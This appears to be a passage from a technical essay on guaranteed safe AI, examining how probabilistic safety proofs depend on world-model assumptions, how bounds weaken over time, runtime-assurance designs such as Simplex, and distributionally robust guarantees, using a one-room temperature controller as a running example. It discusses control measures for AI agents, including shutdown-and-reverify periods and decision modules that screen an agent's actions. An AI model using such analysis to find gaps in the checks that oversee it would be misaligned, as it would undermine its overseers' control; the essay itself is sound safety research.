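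When many similar systems have run for a long time, their record can test the estimates directly. Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012) did this for nuclear power in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*. Safety models put the frequency of large radioactive releases at no more than one per 100,000 reactor-years, which implies about 0.1 releases over the industry's history, but between two and four had occurred. Sornette et al. considered such small counts unreliable, so they also examined 99 incidents that had caused deaths or more than $50,000 of damage. Events costing over a billion dollars were about a hundred times as frequent as the models predicted. This comparison is rough, because it mixes different kinds of facility and uses a risk curve from the 1970s. But the models treated each plant as a closed system and neglected chains of failures, and both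 are plausible reasons why they would underestimate the largest accidents.

General AI agents have no comparable record, so confidence in an argument about them has to come mostly from judgment. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify this confidence in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. They took a small part of a case about cyberattacks, with seven components, and found that 95% confidence in its conclusion required 99.3% confidence in each component. They expected this to be very hard to reach where the components concern future events. The calculation assumes that the components are independent and that all of them must hold, and they note that several different arguments for the same claim might do better. Even 95% confidence leaves P(not A) at 5%, fifty times the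 figure used above.

The formula therefore cannot give a risk estimate by itself, but it shows what a very low estimate requires. If a system would fail 10% of the time when its model is inadequate, a claim of one failure in a million requires both a proof and at least 99.999% confidence in the model.

### A catalog of assumptions

Listing a guarantee's assumptions would at least show where to look for errors. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, did this for cyber-physical systems, which are physical machines controlled by computers. They extracted 321 guarantees and 423 assumptions from 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024. They distinguish an abstract guarantee, true of a model, from an operational guarantee, true of the deployed system. If the abstract guarantee holds and the assumptions are true, the operational guarantee follows.

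They classified about 54% of the assumptions as concerning modeling, such as the form of the model and its fidelity to the machine. Only 8.5% concerned sensing and perception, although a controller that misreads the machine's state will respond to the wrong state. Papers also rarely stated their assumptions about neural networks, and usually treated the networks as ordinary mathematical functions.

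These figures count the assumptions that authors stated, so they do not show which assumptions are most likely to fail. The survey also left out research on human-machine interaction, which partly explains why assumptions about human behavior were rare. Li and colleagues recommend that papers report the probability that the data were misleading separately from the probability that a run fails. This would make guarantees easier to compare, but it would not reveal the gusts if the data contained none and the modeler had assumed normal noise.

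### Levels of world model

For general AI, the world model carries a much larger share of the assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded:

- **Level 0:** There is no explicit world model, and assumptions about the world remain implicit in the training data.
- **Level 1:** A trained simulator that nobody can inspect serves as the world model.
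- **Level 2:** A machine-learned system generates causal models, and people test whether it gives enough weight to models they already have, such as those in the scientific literature.
- **Level 3:** Human experts fully audit the causal models.
- **Level 4:** A formal proof shows that the model is a sound abstraction of the laws of physics.
- **Level 5:** No world model is needed, because the specification must hold in every possible world.

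A higher level gives more reason to trust the model but does not by itself give a value for P(A). An expert might approve a Level 3 noise model for the room without thinking of the window. No guarantee about the room's temperature can reach Level 5, since some possible world has a gust at every step. Level 5 suits properties that depend only on the output.

Dalrymple and his co-authors doubt that people can write accurate enough models by hand for systems that deal directly with human users or the world economy. They expect machine learning to produce these models. They also allow a single system to use rigorous models of its sensors and weaker ones of its social surroundings. The guarantee would then depend on the weaker models wherever the specification concerns people.

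They also suggest building doubt about the model into the result. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 1/10,000 and n = 100, this gives 99%, which is correct for the room with gusts. This is Ord and colleagues' argument with P(X | not A) set to 1, and someone still has to supply ε. Another option is to average over many candidate models, which helps if an adequate one is among them.

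### Has the problem only moved?

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that a world model and a verifier only replace the safety problem with another, which is showing that the model matches the real world well enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather put the effort into threat modeling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't happen.

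In the one-room example, the proof leaves only the question of whether one equation and one noise distribution are right, and thermometer readings can provide evidence about both. This is easier than the original question of whether a controller would stay safe over every possible sequence of 100 disturbances. Threat modeling is still useful, because someone who asks what could go wrong may think of the open window. But it also depends on beliefs about how the world works, and it does not produce a bound.

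For an open-ended agent, checking the model may be as hard as checking the agent's safety, because the main difficulty in both is predicting what people will do with its advice. If so, the objection is strong, but it is weak for any system whose model is much easier to check than its safety.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every strategy for safe AI relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit. This is a fair answer to anyone who prefers testing to proofs, since testing rests on assumptions too. Written assumptions are also easier to criticize than unstated ones. But the reply does not show that the assumptions are true, and a bound of one in a million needs far more support for them than a general statement that a system passed its tests does.

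Dalrymple and his co-authors also argue that an AI system that can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because a system needs to find only one plan that works to cause harm, while a safety proof has to cover every way an approved action could go wrong. The system's knowledge might also exist only in a form that nobody can audit, and they acknowledge that interpretability and accuracy may conflict in models of human behavior.

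### Sound instead of exact

Critics of guaranteed safe AI argue that proofs are about symbols, so they apply to physical systems only as far as the symbols describe those systems correctly. They also argue that many of the worst threats, such as engineered viruses or mass deception, involve human bodies and minds that are too complex to model. Even a perfect model, they add, would need data about the present state of those bodies and minds, which nobody can collect in enough detail.

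The main reply is that an inexact model is enough if it is a *sound over-approximation*, meaning that it allows everything the real system can do and possibly more. Anything proved safe in such a model is safe in reality. For example, suppose every disturbance in the room is smaller than 0.5 degrees. If the deviation is below 1 degree, halving it and adding the disturbance always gives another value below 1, so the room stays safe forever. The proof doesn't require the noise distribution or the exact starting temperature.

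This largely answers the third difficulty for systems like the room, because the result covers every permitted starting state. It also weakens the second, since a model can leave out any detail that does not affect the bound. The first difficulty remains, because the limit of 0.5 degrees is a claim about the physical world, and the gusts violate it.

Raising the limit to include the gusts would make the model sound again, but no proof of safety would be possible, because the model would then allow a gust at any step, including the first. A better model would combine the two kinds of uncertainty. At each step, it would allow a disturbance of any size with probability at most 1 in 5,000, and otherwise keep the disturbance below 0.5 degrees. The probability of failure within 100 steps is then at most 2%. This bound is much weaker than 5.5 × 10⁻¹², but it is true however large the gusts are.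 About ten weeks of readings at one a minute would typically be enough to support the 1 in 5,000, provided that gusts stay as rare as they were during those weeks.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose to treat people in a similar way. The world model would specify a set of possible behaviors for each person, without probabilities, and the verifier would have to check that the specification holds for all of them. This could work well for a household robot. If the behaviors for a child include running in any direction at up to some maximum speed, a robot that always keeps enough distance to stop in time will not run into the child, and nobody has to predict what the child will do.

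The same approach is much less useful for a chatbot. If the model allows readers to respond to a message in any physically possible way, almost any message could lead a reader to hurt someone, and the verifier will have to reject nearly every message. For the guarantee to be useful, the model would need to exclude most of those harmful responses, and each exclusion is a claim about human psychology that could be wrong.

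Biology falls between these cases. Hatfield-Dodds criticizes a proposal to require DNA synthesis machines to prove that their products are safe for humans, noting that biologists do not know what much of the RNA in the human body does. Defenders of guaranteed safe AI have suggested a narrower check of whether any of a virus's proteins can get it into a human cell, since without such a protein it cannot infect a person. This avoids simulating the body but would also reject some useful gene therapies. The check covers only infection, so a sequence that encodes a toxin could pass, and it is sound only if its predictions never miss a protein that can get a virus into a cell.

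## How guarantees weaken with time

The certified failure bound for the one-room example, (1 + 0.581T) × e⁻³⁰, grows with the number of steps T. A bound can grow with time because the real risk adds up, because the proof adds some slack at each step, or because the model has more chances to be wrong. The cause matters because a better certificate can reduce the slack but not the real risk or the errors in the model.

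### Real risk

When the noise is normal with standard deviation 0.1, a room with no deviation has a 1.5 × 10⁻²³ chance of becoming unsafe at the next step. From any other safe state the chance is higher. The probability of staying safe for n steps is therefore at most (1 − 1.5 × 10⁻²³)ⁿ. This goes to zero as n grows, so the room will eventually become unsafe with probability 1.

The accumulation of risk hardly matters for a real room, where the actual risk is at most about 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ per step. At one step a minute, the chance of failure stays below one half for some 200 billion years. But a system that makes one decision a second, each with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, will almost certainly fail within two months.

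If no disturbance ever exceeds 0.4 degrees, the guarantee is permanent because the room can never become unsafe, as in the earlier example with a limit of 0.5. Normally distributed noise would exceed 0.4 degrees about once every 16,000 steps, or 11 days at one step a minute.

The survey *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021) shows that a system has a positive probability of staying in a closed and bounded safe set forever, from at least one starting state, exactly when the set contains a region that the system can never leave, called an absorbing set. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) proves a version for bounded noise. If every disturbance in the permitted range can occur, the system has a positive probability of staying safe forever only if the safe set contains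 a region that no sequence of permitted disturbances can make it leave.

In the one-room example, the smallest such region extends to twice the largest disturbance. If disturbances can reach 0.49 degrees, it extends to 0.98 and the room stays safe permanently. If they can reach 0.51, the region would have to extend to 1.02, which is outside the safe range, and the probability of permanent safety drops to zero. The risk over any realistic period still stays negligible, because a room that starts with no deviation would need at least six disturbances in a row near the maximum, all in the same direction, to become unsafe.

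### A guarantee of permanent safety that was false

*Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020) claimed to guarantee that continuous-time systems with persistent noise stay safe forever with probability 1. One of its methods uses a function h that is positive inside the safe set and zero at the edge. The controller must keep the expected rate of change of h at or above −h. Without noise, this works because h can shrink no faster than exponentially, so it never reaches zero.

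*Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (Clark and Fan, 2023) gives a simple counterexample to the theorem that these functions guarantee safety with probability 1. A quantity follows Brownian motion, meaning that only random noise moves it, and it is safe while it is at or above zero. With h(x) = x as the barrier function, the theorem requires the expected rate of change of h to be at least −x in the safe set. That rate is 0, so the condition holds, and the theorem implies that the quantity never becomes negative. But if it starts at 1, it has about a 16% chance of being negative one unit of time later.

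The original proof split time into intervals at the moments when h crosses a chosen level and established the claim on each interval. The intervals cover all time only if the crossings go on forever. When Brownian motion reaches a level, it immediately crosses it infinitely often, so all the crossing times coincide and the intervals cover no time after that moment. Five later papers had used the false guarantee, according to So and colleagues.

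They also gave a new proof for the paper's other method, which uses a function that becomes infinite at the edge of the safe set. That guarantee does hold, but only if the push away from the edge grows without limit, and fast enough, as the system approaches it. If the noise has constant strength, a push proportional to 1/h can suffice, while one proportional to 1/√h still lets the system leave the safe set with positive probability. Real motors and heaters have a maximum output, so they cannot meet this condition.

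### Slack in the proof

The exponential certificate for the room adds 0.581 × e⁻³⁰, or about 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁴, to the failure bound at every step. This is more than 10,000 times the real risk per step, because a single amount has to cover the worst state, and the room is rarely in that state.

The error of finite approximations also grows with the horizon. Tkachev and Abate (2012), in *Characterization and computation of infinite-horizon specifications over Markov processes*, avoid this by using absorbing sets to reduce an infinite-horizon problem to a finite-horizon one.

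For certificates, one remedy is to use a different function at each step. Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026), in *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems*, compared this with a single fixed function. Their fixed certificate R is a nonnegative function that puts a lower bound on the probability of reaching the target safely within H steps. It is at least γ at every starting state, at most α at unsafe states and at most 1 + α in the target. Elsewhere, R may exceed its expected next value by at most β. The probability of success is then at least

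γ − α − Hβ.

The time-varying certificate uses a separate function, with its own allowances, for each number of steps remaining. The term Hβ becomes the sum β₁ + β₂ + … + β_H, and each allowance can be as small as possible for its step. This resembles the backward recursion that computes the exact probability, but with a polynomial in place of the exact score at each step.

The table gives the certified probabilities of success for a two-dimensional test system and a three-dimensional aircraft model. In simulation, the test system succeeded in 96% of runs and the aircraft model in 99%.

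| System | Steps allowed | Fixed certificate | Time-varying certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional | 10 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Two-dimensional | 20 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Aircraft | 10 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| Aircraft | 20 | 0.00 | 0.82 |
| Aircraft | 30 | 0.70 | 0.99 |

For the two-dimensional system, doubling the horizon from 10 to 20 steps lowered the fixed bound on the probability of success from 0.84 to 0.79. The real probability cannot have fallen, because a run that succeeds within 10 steps also succeeds within 20. The bound of 0.84 therefore still holds for 20 steps, and the whole decline comes from the bound becoming looser. The time-varying bounds rise with the horizon, as the real probability does when the system has more time to reach its target.

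The time-varying certificates also used simpler polynomials, of degree 6 for the aircraft, compared with degrees 10 to 24 for the fixed ones. But for polynomials of the same degree, Mazouz and colleagues estimate that a time-varying certificate over H steps takes (H + 1)³ times as much computation as a fixed one in the worst case. The 30-step aircraft bound took 19 minutes to compute, compared with 7 for the fixed certificate. An agent that makes one decision a second for a year would need more than 30 million functions, too many for this method. A variant covers an unlimited horizon by letting the function change for a limited number of steps and then requiring a final condition with no allowance. With 20 changing steps, it certified 0.95 for the two-dimensional system and 0.99 for the aircraft.

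### A model that may be wrong at each step

The model may be wrong even if the controller is made safer or the proof tighter. To allow for a chance ε of this, the formula (1 − ε)ⁿ from Dalrymple and colleagues lowers the guaranteed probability at each of n steps. A controller that makes one decision a second for a year takes about 31.6 million steps, so keeping the probability at 99.9% requires an ε of about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. If ε is 1/10,000, the rate of gusts in the one-room example, the probability falls below 50% in under two hours.

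Showing that ε is as low as 3 × 10⁻¹¹ would be very hard. Even if errors were independent and equally likely at every step, 95% confidence would require about 3,000 years of error-free observation at one step a second. Three thousand copies of the agent could take as many steps in one year, but the evidence would still not cover unusual situations that none of them met.

The formula also depends on what it means for a model to be "wrong" at a step. The formula holds if, at each step and whatever has happened so far, the world follows the model with probability at least 1 − ε and otherwise may do anything. Gusts that arrive independently fit this description. The world then follows the model for all n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the proof itself gives only a probability p of safety, the result is p × (1 − ε)ⁿ.

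The bound ε on the probability of error at each step must hold whatever has happened so far. Suppose someone opens the window exactly once in every 100 steps, at a random moment, and the model leaves this out. The model is wrong with probability 1% at any given step, so the formula gives 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, for 100 steps without an error. The true probability is zero, because the window is certain to open during those steps. If ε is only an average over possible histories, the valid bound is 1 − nε, which is also zero here. For strong guarantees the two expressions are nearly equal, and both give 99.9% in the year-long example.

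The limit ε must also hold in every state that the system can reach. For example, a model of the room that left out the heater's maximum power would be accurate on ordinary days but wrong when the room was very cold, which is when errors matter most. Measurements from ordinary days would therefore understate ε.

When errors persist, the formula can greatly understate the guarantee. If the model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong for the whole year and is otherwise right for the whole year, the guarantee holds with probability 99.99% at any horizon. With ε = 1/10,000 at each step, the formula gives practically zero for the year, which is a valid but useless lower bound. A year without an error is also weaker evidence in this case, closer to one observation than to 31.6 million.

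Many persistent errors are small inaccuracies. Suppose the room keeps 0.6 of its deviation at each step, while the model assumes 0.5. The model is then slightly wrong almost all the time. At a deviation of 0.1, the true and modeled distributions of the next state overlap by about 96%. With ε set to 4%, the formula's guarantee of safety over 100 steps would be less than 2%, although the real chance of failure in that time is only about 10⁻¹³.

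It is better to treat such an error as an unknown constant. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* does this by adding the unknown parameters to the state, where they stay constant throughout a run. A certificate for the enlarged system covers every parameter value in a chosen range. In the one-room example, if the fraction is between 0.4 and 0.55 and no disturbance exceeds 0.4 degrees, the next deviation is always below 0.95 and the room stays safe forever. The guarantee must still account for the chance that the fraction lies outside that range, but only once instead of at every step.

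The formula therefore suits errors that happen anew each time, such as gusts, but not a constant with the wrong value. An open-ended agent would face both kinds of error. A user's unexpected reply is a new error, while a mistaken theory of how users respond to flattery would affect every conversation.

### Stopping and verifying again

The simplest way to limit accumulated risk is to stop the machine in a state where it stays safe without further control. The guarantee then has to cover only the time until the machine reaches that state. Wu and colleagues divide their proof this way. They first find a region that the system cannot leave, using only its equations and the range of the disturbances. They then use samples of the disturbances to bound the probability of reaching that region safely within a fixed number of steps. The resulting guarantee is permanent and doesn't require knowing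 the distribution of the disturbances, but it does require the correct range.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest limiting how long an AI system may operate. At the end of each period, it would shut down or enter a safe mode unless a new verification succeeded. Shorter periods make each proof easier, and each renewal is an opportunity to correct the model. But risk still accumulates across renewals. A year of one-day deployments, each with a certified failure probability of one in a million, allows a total failure probability of up to about 365 in a million. Short deployments reduce the yearly total only if something learned in one period makes the next one safer or leads someone to stop the deployments.

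Dalrymple and his co-authors point out that switching off a controller can itself be dangerous, as in a moving car, so they call for a trustworthy backup system that can bring the machine to a safe state.

### Verifying only that a backup can recover

The Simplex architecture, an established design in control engineering, pairs a capable but unverified controller with a simple, verified backup. A decision module switches to the backup while the backup can still recover. Suppose the room's disturbances never exceed 0.4 degrees and the backup is the rule u = −0.5x. The module can then accept any command u from the unverified controller that keeps x + u between −0.6 and 0.6, because the next deviation will be below 1 and the backup can keep the room safe from there. The module only needs to check this condition, regardless of how the controller computed u.

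*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removed the need to verify the backup controller in advance. At each step, the main controller proposes a command, and the backup controller adds further commands to form a plan. The decision module checks whether this plan, with its last command repeated forever, keeps the system safe under every permitted disturbance. If the plan passes, the system carries out the first command and the module stores the rest. If the plan fails, or the check takes too long, the system continues with the stored plan. Since the stored plan has already passed the same check, the system stays safe even if both controllers are faulty.

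Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on simulated F-16 aircraft that flew toward one another across a circle. When the backup neural networks controlled three aircraft on their own, two of the aircraft came within 175 feet of each other. With the decision module, fifteen aircraft crossed the circle and stayed at least 1,500.5 feet apart, just above the required 1,500. In a test with twelve robots, the module rejected the proposed plan ten times, and all the robots still arrived without a collision.

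Defenders of guaranteed safe AI have proposed this kind of design because the powerful controller then needs verification only a step or two ahead. Someone must still show that the backup plan is safe forever, which is feasible when the plan is simple, such as parking a car or landing a drone. The initial plan for the F-16s was to fly in circles forever, which works only in the model because the model leaves out fuel. A real aircraft would eventually have to land, although circling could give people time to intervene.

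The check also assumes an accurate model and a limited range of disturbances. With normally distributed noise, which has no limit, no plan for the room would pass, because every plan fails under some possible disturbance.

### Actions that nobody can recall

For an agent that works through text and code, the natural backup plan is to stop acting. A state would then be recoverable if the world stayed safe after the agent stopped. A parked car usually meets this condition, but an agent that has sent an email may not, because the recipient can still act on it. Software the agent installed may also keep running, and a method it published remains available to anyone who saw it.

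Before allowing such an action, the decision module would have to show that nothing harmful can follow from it, whatever people do next. This is the original safety problem with an unlimited horizon, so looking only two steps ahead no longer makes it easier. Short deployments have the same limitation, because an agent that runs for one day can cause harm a year later. The definition of guaranteed safe AI requires the world model to cover all future effects relevant to the specification. A guarantee covering only harm on the day of operation would be easier to prove but would omit delayed harm.

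Designers can make some actions recoverable by delaying their effects. People can cancel a queued email until it is sent, delete code in an isolated test environment, and undo edits to a document with a saved history. They can often roll back new software, but a rollback does not retrieve private data the software has already sent elsewhere.

The most demanding checks could then apply only to irrevocable actions. Suppose an agent makes one decision a second but sends only 200 emails a day, and everything else it does is recoverable. Over a year, the number of actions that need a lasting guarantee falls from 31.6 million to 73,000. For a 99.9% guarantee over that year, each email may carry a risk of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁸, some 430 times the limit if every decision needed a lasting guarantee. This is an improvement, but the check on each email must still cover everything its readers might later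 do with it.

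## Guarantees that hold for a set of distributions

A modeler who doubts a noise model can instead use a set of candidate distributions, called an *ambiguity set*. The proven bound must then hold for every distribution in the set. The quadratic certificate for the one-room example already proves its bound for all noise with mean zero and a standard deviation of at most 0.1.

### The worst case, one step at a time

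A *Markov decision process* is a model with states, actions and a transition law that depends only on the present state and action. In a *robust* Markov decision process, a set of possible transition laws replaces the single one, and a policy's value is its result under the worst law in the set. In the *interval* version, each transition probability may lie anywhere between a lower and an upper limit.

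The worst case comes from the same backward recursion that gives the probability of safety under a known noise model, except that each state receives the average score of its successors under the least favorable distribution in the set. Suppose a room can be comfortable, borderline or unsafe at the next step, and the scores, which are the chances of staying safe afterward, are 0.99, 0.90 and 0. If these outcomes have probabilities 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01, the average score is 0.9765.

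Now suppose that the three probabilities are known only to lie in the intervals [0.93, 0.97], [0.02, 0.06] and [0, 0.02]. We find the worst combination by setting each probability to its lower limit, which uses up 0.95, and assigning the remaining 0.05 to the worst outcomes first. The unsafe outcome gets 0.02, its upper limit, and the borderline outcome gets the other 0.03. The probabilities are then 0.93, 0.05 and 0.02, and the score drops to 0.9657.

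This step-by-step calculation assumes *rectangularity*, which means that the distribution that applies in one state does not restrict which distributions can apply in the others. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) shows how this assumption makes it possible to compute the best policy efficiently, and treats the problem as a game between the controller and an opponent who picks the distribution.

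Rectangularity can make a bound too pessimistic. Suppose a task succeeds if a coin lands heads and then tails, and the coin has a fixed chance of heads somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. The task succeeds with probability at least 0.24. But if the chance of heads may change between tosses, the guaranteed probability falls to 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Control Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Safety and Reach-Avoid Specifications*, accept the looser bound because a fixed but unknown distribution would make their problem intractable. Their guarantee also covers noise whose distribution changes over time, provided the distribution stays within the set.

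### The price of an error at every step

The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the most that the probability of any event can differ between them. A total-variation ball of radius ρ contains every distribution within distance ρ of the modeled one. If the true noise distribution lies in this ball at every step, the true probability of failure within T steps exceeds the modeled probability by at most Tρ. This is because replacing the modeled noise with the true noise at a single step changes the probability of failure by at most ρ, so replacing it at all T steps, one after another, changes it by at most Tρ.

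For the room, with ρ = 10⁻⁴ and T = 100, the bound rises from 5.5 × 10⁻¹² to 1%. The noise with gusts lies in this ball because it follows the model in all but 1 in 10,000 steps. It causes failure in about 1% of runs, so no bound that holds for the whole ball could be noticeably lower. When the modeled risk is negligible, 1 − (1 − ρ)ᵀ is a slightly tighter bound, and it matches the formula Dalrymple and colleagues give for a model that may be wrong at each step.

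Justifying a small ρ takes a lot of evidence. If an event has a 1 in 10,000 chance at each step, the chance of seeing n independent steps without it is 0.9999ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about n = 30,000. So about 30,000 independent readings without the event show, with 95% confidence, that it is rarer than 1 in 10,000. In general, the number of readings needed is about 3/ρ.

| ρ | Failure within 100 steps, at most | Uneventful readings needed | Time at one a minute |
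|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 63% | 300 | 5 hours |
| 10⁻³ | 9.5% | 3,000 | 2 days |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1% | 30,000 | 3 weeks |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.01% | 3 million | 6 years |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.0001% | 300 million | 570 years |

These readings provide evidence only about an event named in advance. For the room, a suitable event is a disturbance of 0.5 degrees or more, because the room cannot become unsafe without one. Three weeks of readings with no such disturbance support the claim that the probability of failure over 100 steps is at most 1%, whatever the distribution of the noise.

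No finite number of readings could show that the noise is within 10⁻⁴ of a normal distribution in total variation distance, because the readings would also be consistent with noise that takes only a very large but finite number of values. The distance between such noise and any normal distribution is 1, the maximum.

Total variation also doesn't account for the size of an error. If the disturbances average 0.01 degrees instead of zero, the room is practically as safe as before, but the total variation distance from the model is about 4%, and Tρ exceeds 100% after 25 steps.

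### Errors measured by distance

The *Wasserstein distance* takes size into account by measuring how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. In the Wasserstein-2 version, moving a share q of the probability by a distance d adds q × d² to a total, and the distance between the distributions is the square root of the smallest possible total. Shifting every disturbance by 0.01 degrees gives a distance of 0.01. The gusts move 1/10,000 of the probability by 2 degrees, which adds 0.0004, so their distance from the model is at most 0.02. A Wasserstein-2 ball of radius 0.02 around the model therefore contains both errors.

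The ball also contains noise more dangerous than the gusts. A gust of 2 degrees is larger than it needs to be to make the room unsafe, since a deviation of 1 degree is already unsafe. If the same 0.0004 were used to enlarge the largest ordinary disturbances until they just reached the limit, a room with no deviation would become unsafe at the next step with probability about 1 in 1,000. This is ten times the rate of the gusts, and over 100 steps it adds up to a risk of at least 9%. An engineer who chose this ball to cover the gusts could not certify a failure probability below 9%, although the gusts themselves cause a failure probability of only 1%.

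The quadratic certificate is much less sensitive to the radius. Within the ball, the noise has a mean of at most 0.02 in either direction and a root-mean-square size of at most 0.12. This raises the allowance c from 0.01 to about 0.0145 and the bound for 10 steps from 10% to 14.5%. The exponential certificate gives no bound at any radius above zero unless it is capped, because every such ball contains noise with a tiny chance of an enormous disturbance.

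A Wasserstein ball contains infinitely many distributions, but Chen and colleagues show how to find the worst one by a finite calculation when the model is a list of recorded disturbances. Let v(w) be the score of the state that follows disturbance w, let ŵ stand for a recorded disturbance, and let θ be the radius. For Wasserstein-2, the worst expected score is the maximum, over all λ ≥ 0, of

average over ŵ of [minimum over w of (v(w) + λ(w − ŵ)²)] − λθ².

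Here λ sets the penalty for moving probability. The opponent replaces each recorded disturbance with the most harmful one, taking this penalty into account. With θ = 0, the result is the ordinary average over the recorded disturbances. With a very large θ, it is the score after the single worst disturbance, as in the older style of robust control that uses no probabilities.

### What the extra caution costs

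Chen and colleagues tested their method on a simulated heating system. The controller needed at least a 90% chance of bringing a room from about 23.7 degrees to between 24.4 and 24.6 within 12 steps, without leaving the range from 23 to 26. The true disturbances were uniformly distributed between −0.12 and 0.12, but the design method received only a few samples of them. They repeated the experiment 100 times for each setting and counted how many of the controllers met the 90% requirement under the true disturbances.

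| Samples | Radius | Controllers that met the requirement, robust design | Same, trusting the samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 99 | 54 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 100 | 66 |
| 10 | 0.025 | 99 | 68 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 100 | 74 |
| 40 | 0.005 | 100 | 86 |

Nearly every robust controller was also optimal for the true noise, so robustness sacrificed almost no performance. Chen and his co-authors note that their theory does not guarantee this result, since the proof holds only if the ambiguity set contains the true distribution. With a single sample and the Wasserstein-1 distance they used, which weights probability mass by how far it must move, the set excludes the true distribution whenever the sample is further than 0.098 from zero. This happens in about 18% of draws, yet 99 of the 100 controllers succeeded.

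A bound can be true even when the ambiguity set does not contain the true distribution. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) proves that the smallest radius that makes a bound reliable is never larger than the smallest radius that reliably contains the true distribution. Using the smaller radius can make the bound less conservative, but this requires knowing how the particular decision depends on the noise.

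In other problems, the certified probability falls quickly as the set grows. *Efficient Strategy Synthesis for Switched Stochastic Systems with Distributional Uncertainty* (2022) considers a vehicle that must reach a target within 40 steps while avoiding obstacles, choosing among eight directions at each step. The method divides a square of side 1 into 1,600 cells and computes a lower and an upper bound on the probability of success from each cell. The noise model came from ten samples. The average gap between the two bounds was 0.05 with a Wasserstein-2 radius of 0.005, 0.18 with a radius of 0.010, and 0.33 with a radius of 0.015.

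The upper bound stayed the same throughout, so the certified probability of success fell by 0.28 on average between the smallest radius and the largest, which was still less than the width of one cell. The vehicle's strategy hardly changed, so almost all of the drop came from covering more distributions.

The choice of set matters as much as its size. At the smallest radius, a version of the method based on interval Markov decision processes had an average gap of 0.83, compared with 0.05 for a more precise version. The interval version limits each transition separately but omits the noise's overall limit on moving probability, so the opponent can in effect use the same allowance several times. Enforcing the overall limit takes more computation, but a dual calculation similar to the one above reduced the time for the more precise version from ten hours to 76 seconds.

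One can also fix the probability and ask how large the set of distributions can be. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* does this for a random walk that starts near 2 and must reach 90 with probability at least 0.9. The controller can push the walk forward by up to 0.6 per step, while the drift and noise strength depend on unknown constants. The program divides the possible values of these constants into boxes and tries to prove, for each box, either that some controller meets the requirement throughout the box or that every controller misses the target with probability at least 0.1.

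The researchers ran three variants of this problem with two different solvers. With the faster solver for each variant, the program settled at least 80% of the range in about two minutes or less. When they required 87.5%, one variant exceeded the 15-minute time limit with both solvers. The result is a map of where the guarantee holds, which is easier to compare with measurements than a single worst-case number. Because the constants stay fixed during a run, the method also avoids the pessimism of the coin example.

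### Choosing the radius

*Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) lets the designer either prescribe the radius or use statistics to obtain an upper limit from data. Either way, the certificate applies only if the radius is large enough.

Data alone are rarely enough, even in control. If the noise has a one-in-a-million chance of a 1,000-degree disturbance, removing that chance changes the distribution by a Wasserstein-2 distance of about 1, but a year of readings taken once a minute would probably not include such a disturbance. Statistical methods therefore need some prior limit on the noise. *Temporal Logic Control for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems Under Unknown Disturbances* (2024) notes that earlier methods for general systems need many samples for high confidence and assume a known variance or range, which is often unrealistic.

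Finite abstractions simplify the problem because they require only the probability of landing in each cell, not the full noise distribution. *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions* (2023) uses samples of the noise to estimate an interval for each of these probabilities, with a stated confidence that the intervals contain the true probabilities. Adding samples narrows the intervals. The noise can have any distribution, but the samples must come from the same source as the noise that will affect the machine.

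This last condition is the hardest to satisfy for a general AI agent. Its developers can collect many conversations and test runs, but these depend on one another and come from a different setting.

Dependence between readings can alone remove most of the evidence. Suppose gusts occur only in windy weeks. The 30,000 readings in the table then amount to three observations, one per week. If all three weeks were calm, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than 63% of weeks are windy.

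The number of samples is less of an obstacle for a popular AI system. It would take about 220 million emails without harm to support the limit of 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ per email derived above from the yearly target of 99.9%. A million copies of the agent, each sending 200 emails a day, would send that many in just over a day. However, the copies share the same flaws, and one news event can affect all the recipients at once. Harm may also take months to appear, or nobody may trace it to an email. The most relevant data also exist only after the agent has been deployed without the guarantee.

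Test data can be collected before deployment, but then someone has to choose a radius, meaning how far deployment might differ from the tests, because no number of tests can determine it. The radius needed also depends on the unit of measurement. If a model predicts each word of a person's reply to within a total variation distance of 1%, the error over a 100-word reply can reach 63%, so a ball around the distribution of whole replies would have to be very large. A more practical set would limit only the probability of the few kinds of reply that lead to harm, but someone would again have to specify them.

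### Imprecise probability and infra-Bayesianism

Imprecise probability is the branch of probability theory that represents uncertainty by a set of distributions, known as a *credal set*. An event then has a lower and an upper probability. In the earlier model of the room that allows large disturbances with probability at most 1 in 5,000, the probability of failure within 100 steps lies between zero and 2%. Nothing in the model makes any value in this range more likely than another. Economists call this kind of uncertainty *Knightian* to distinguish it from risk with known odds.

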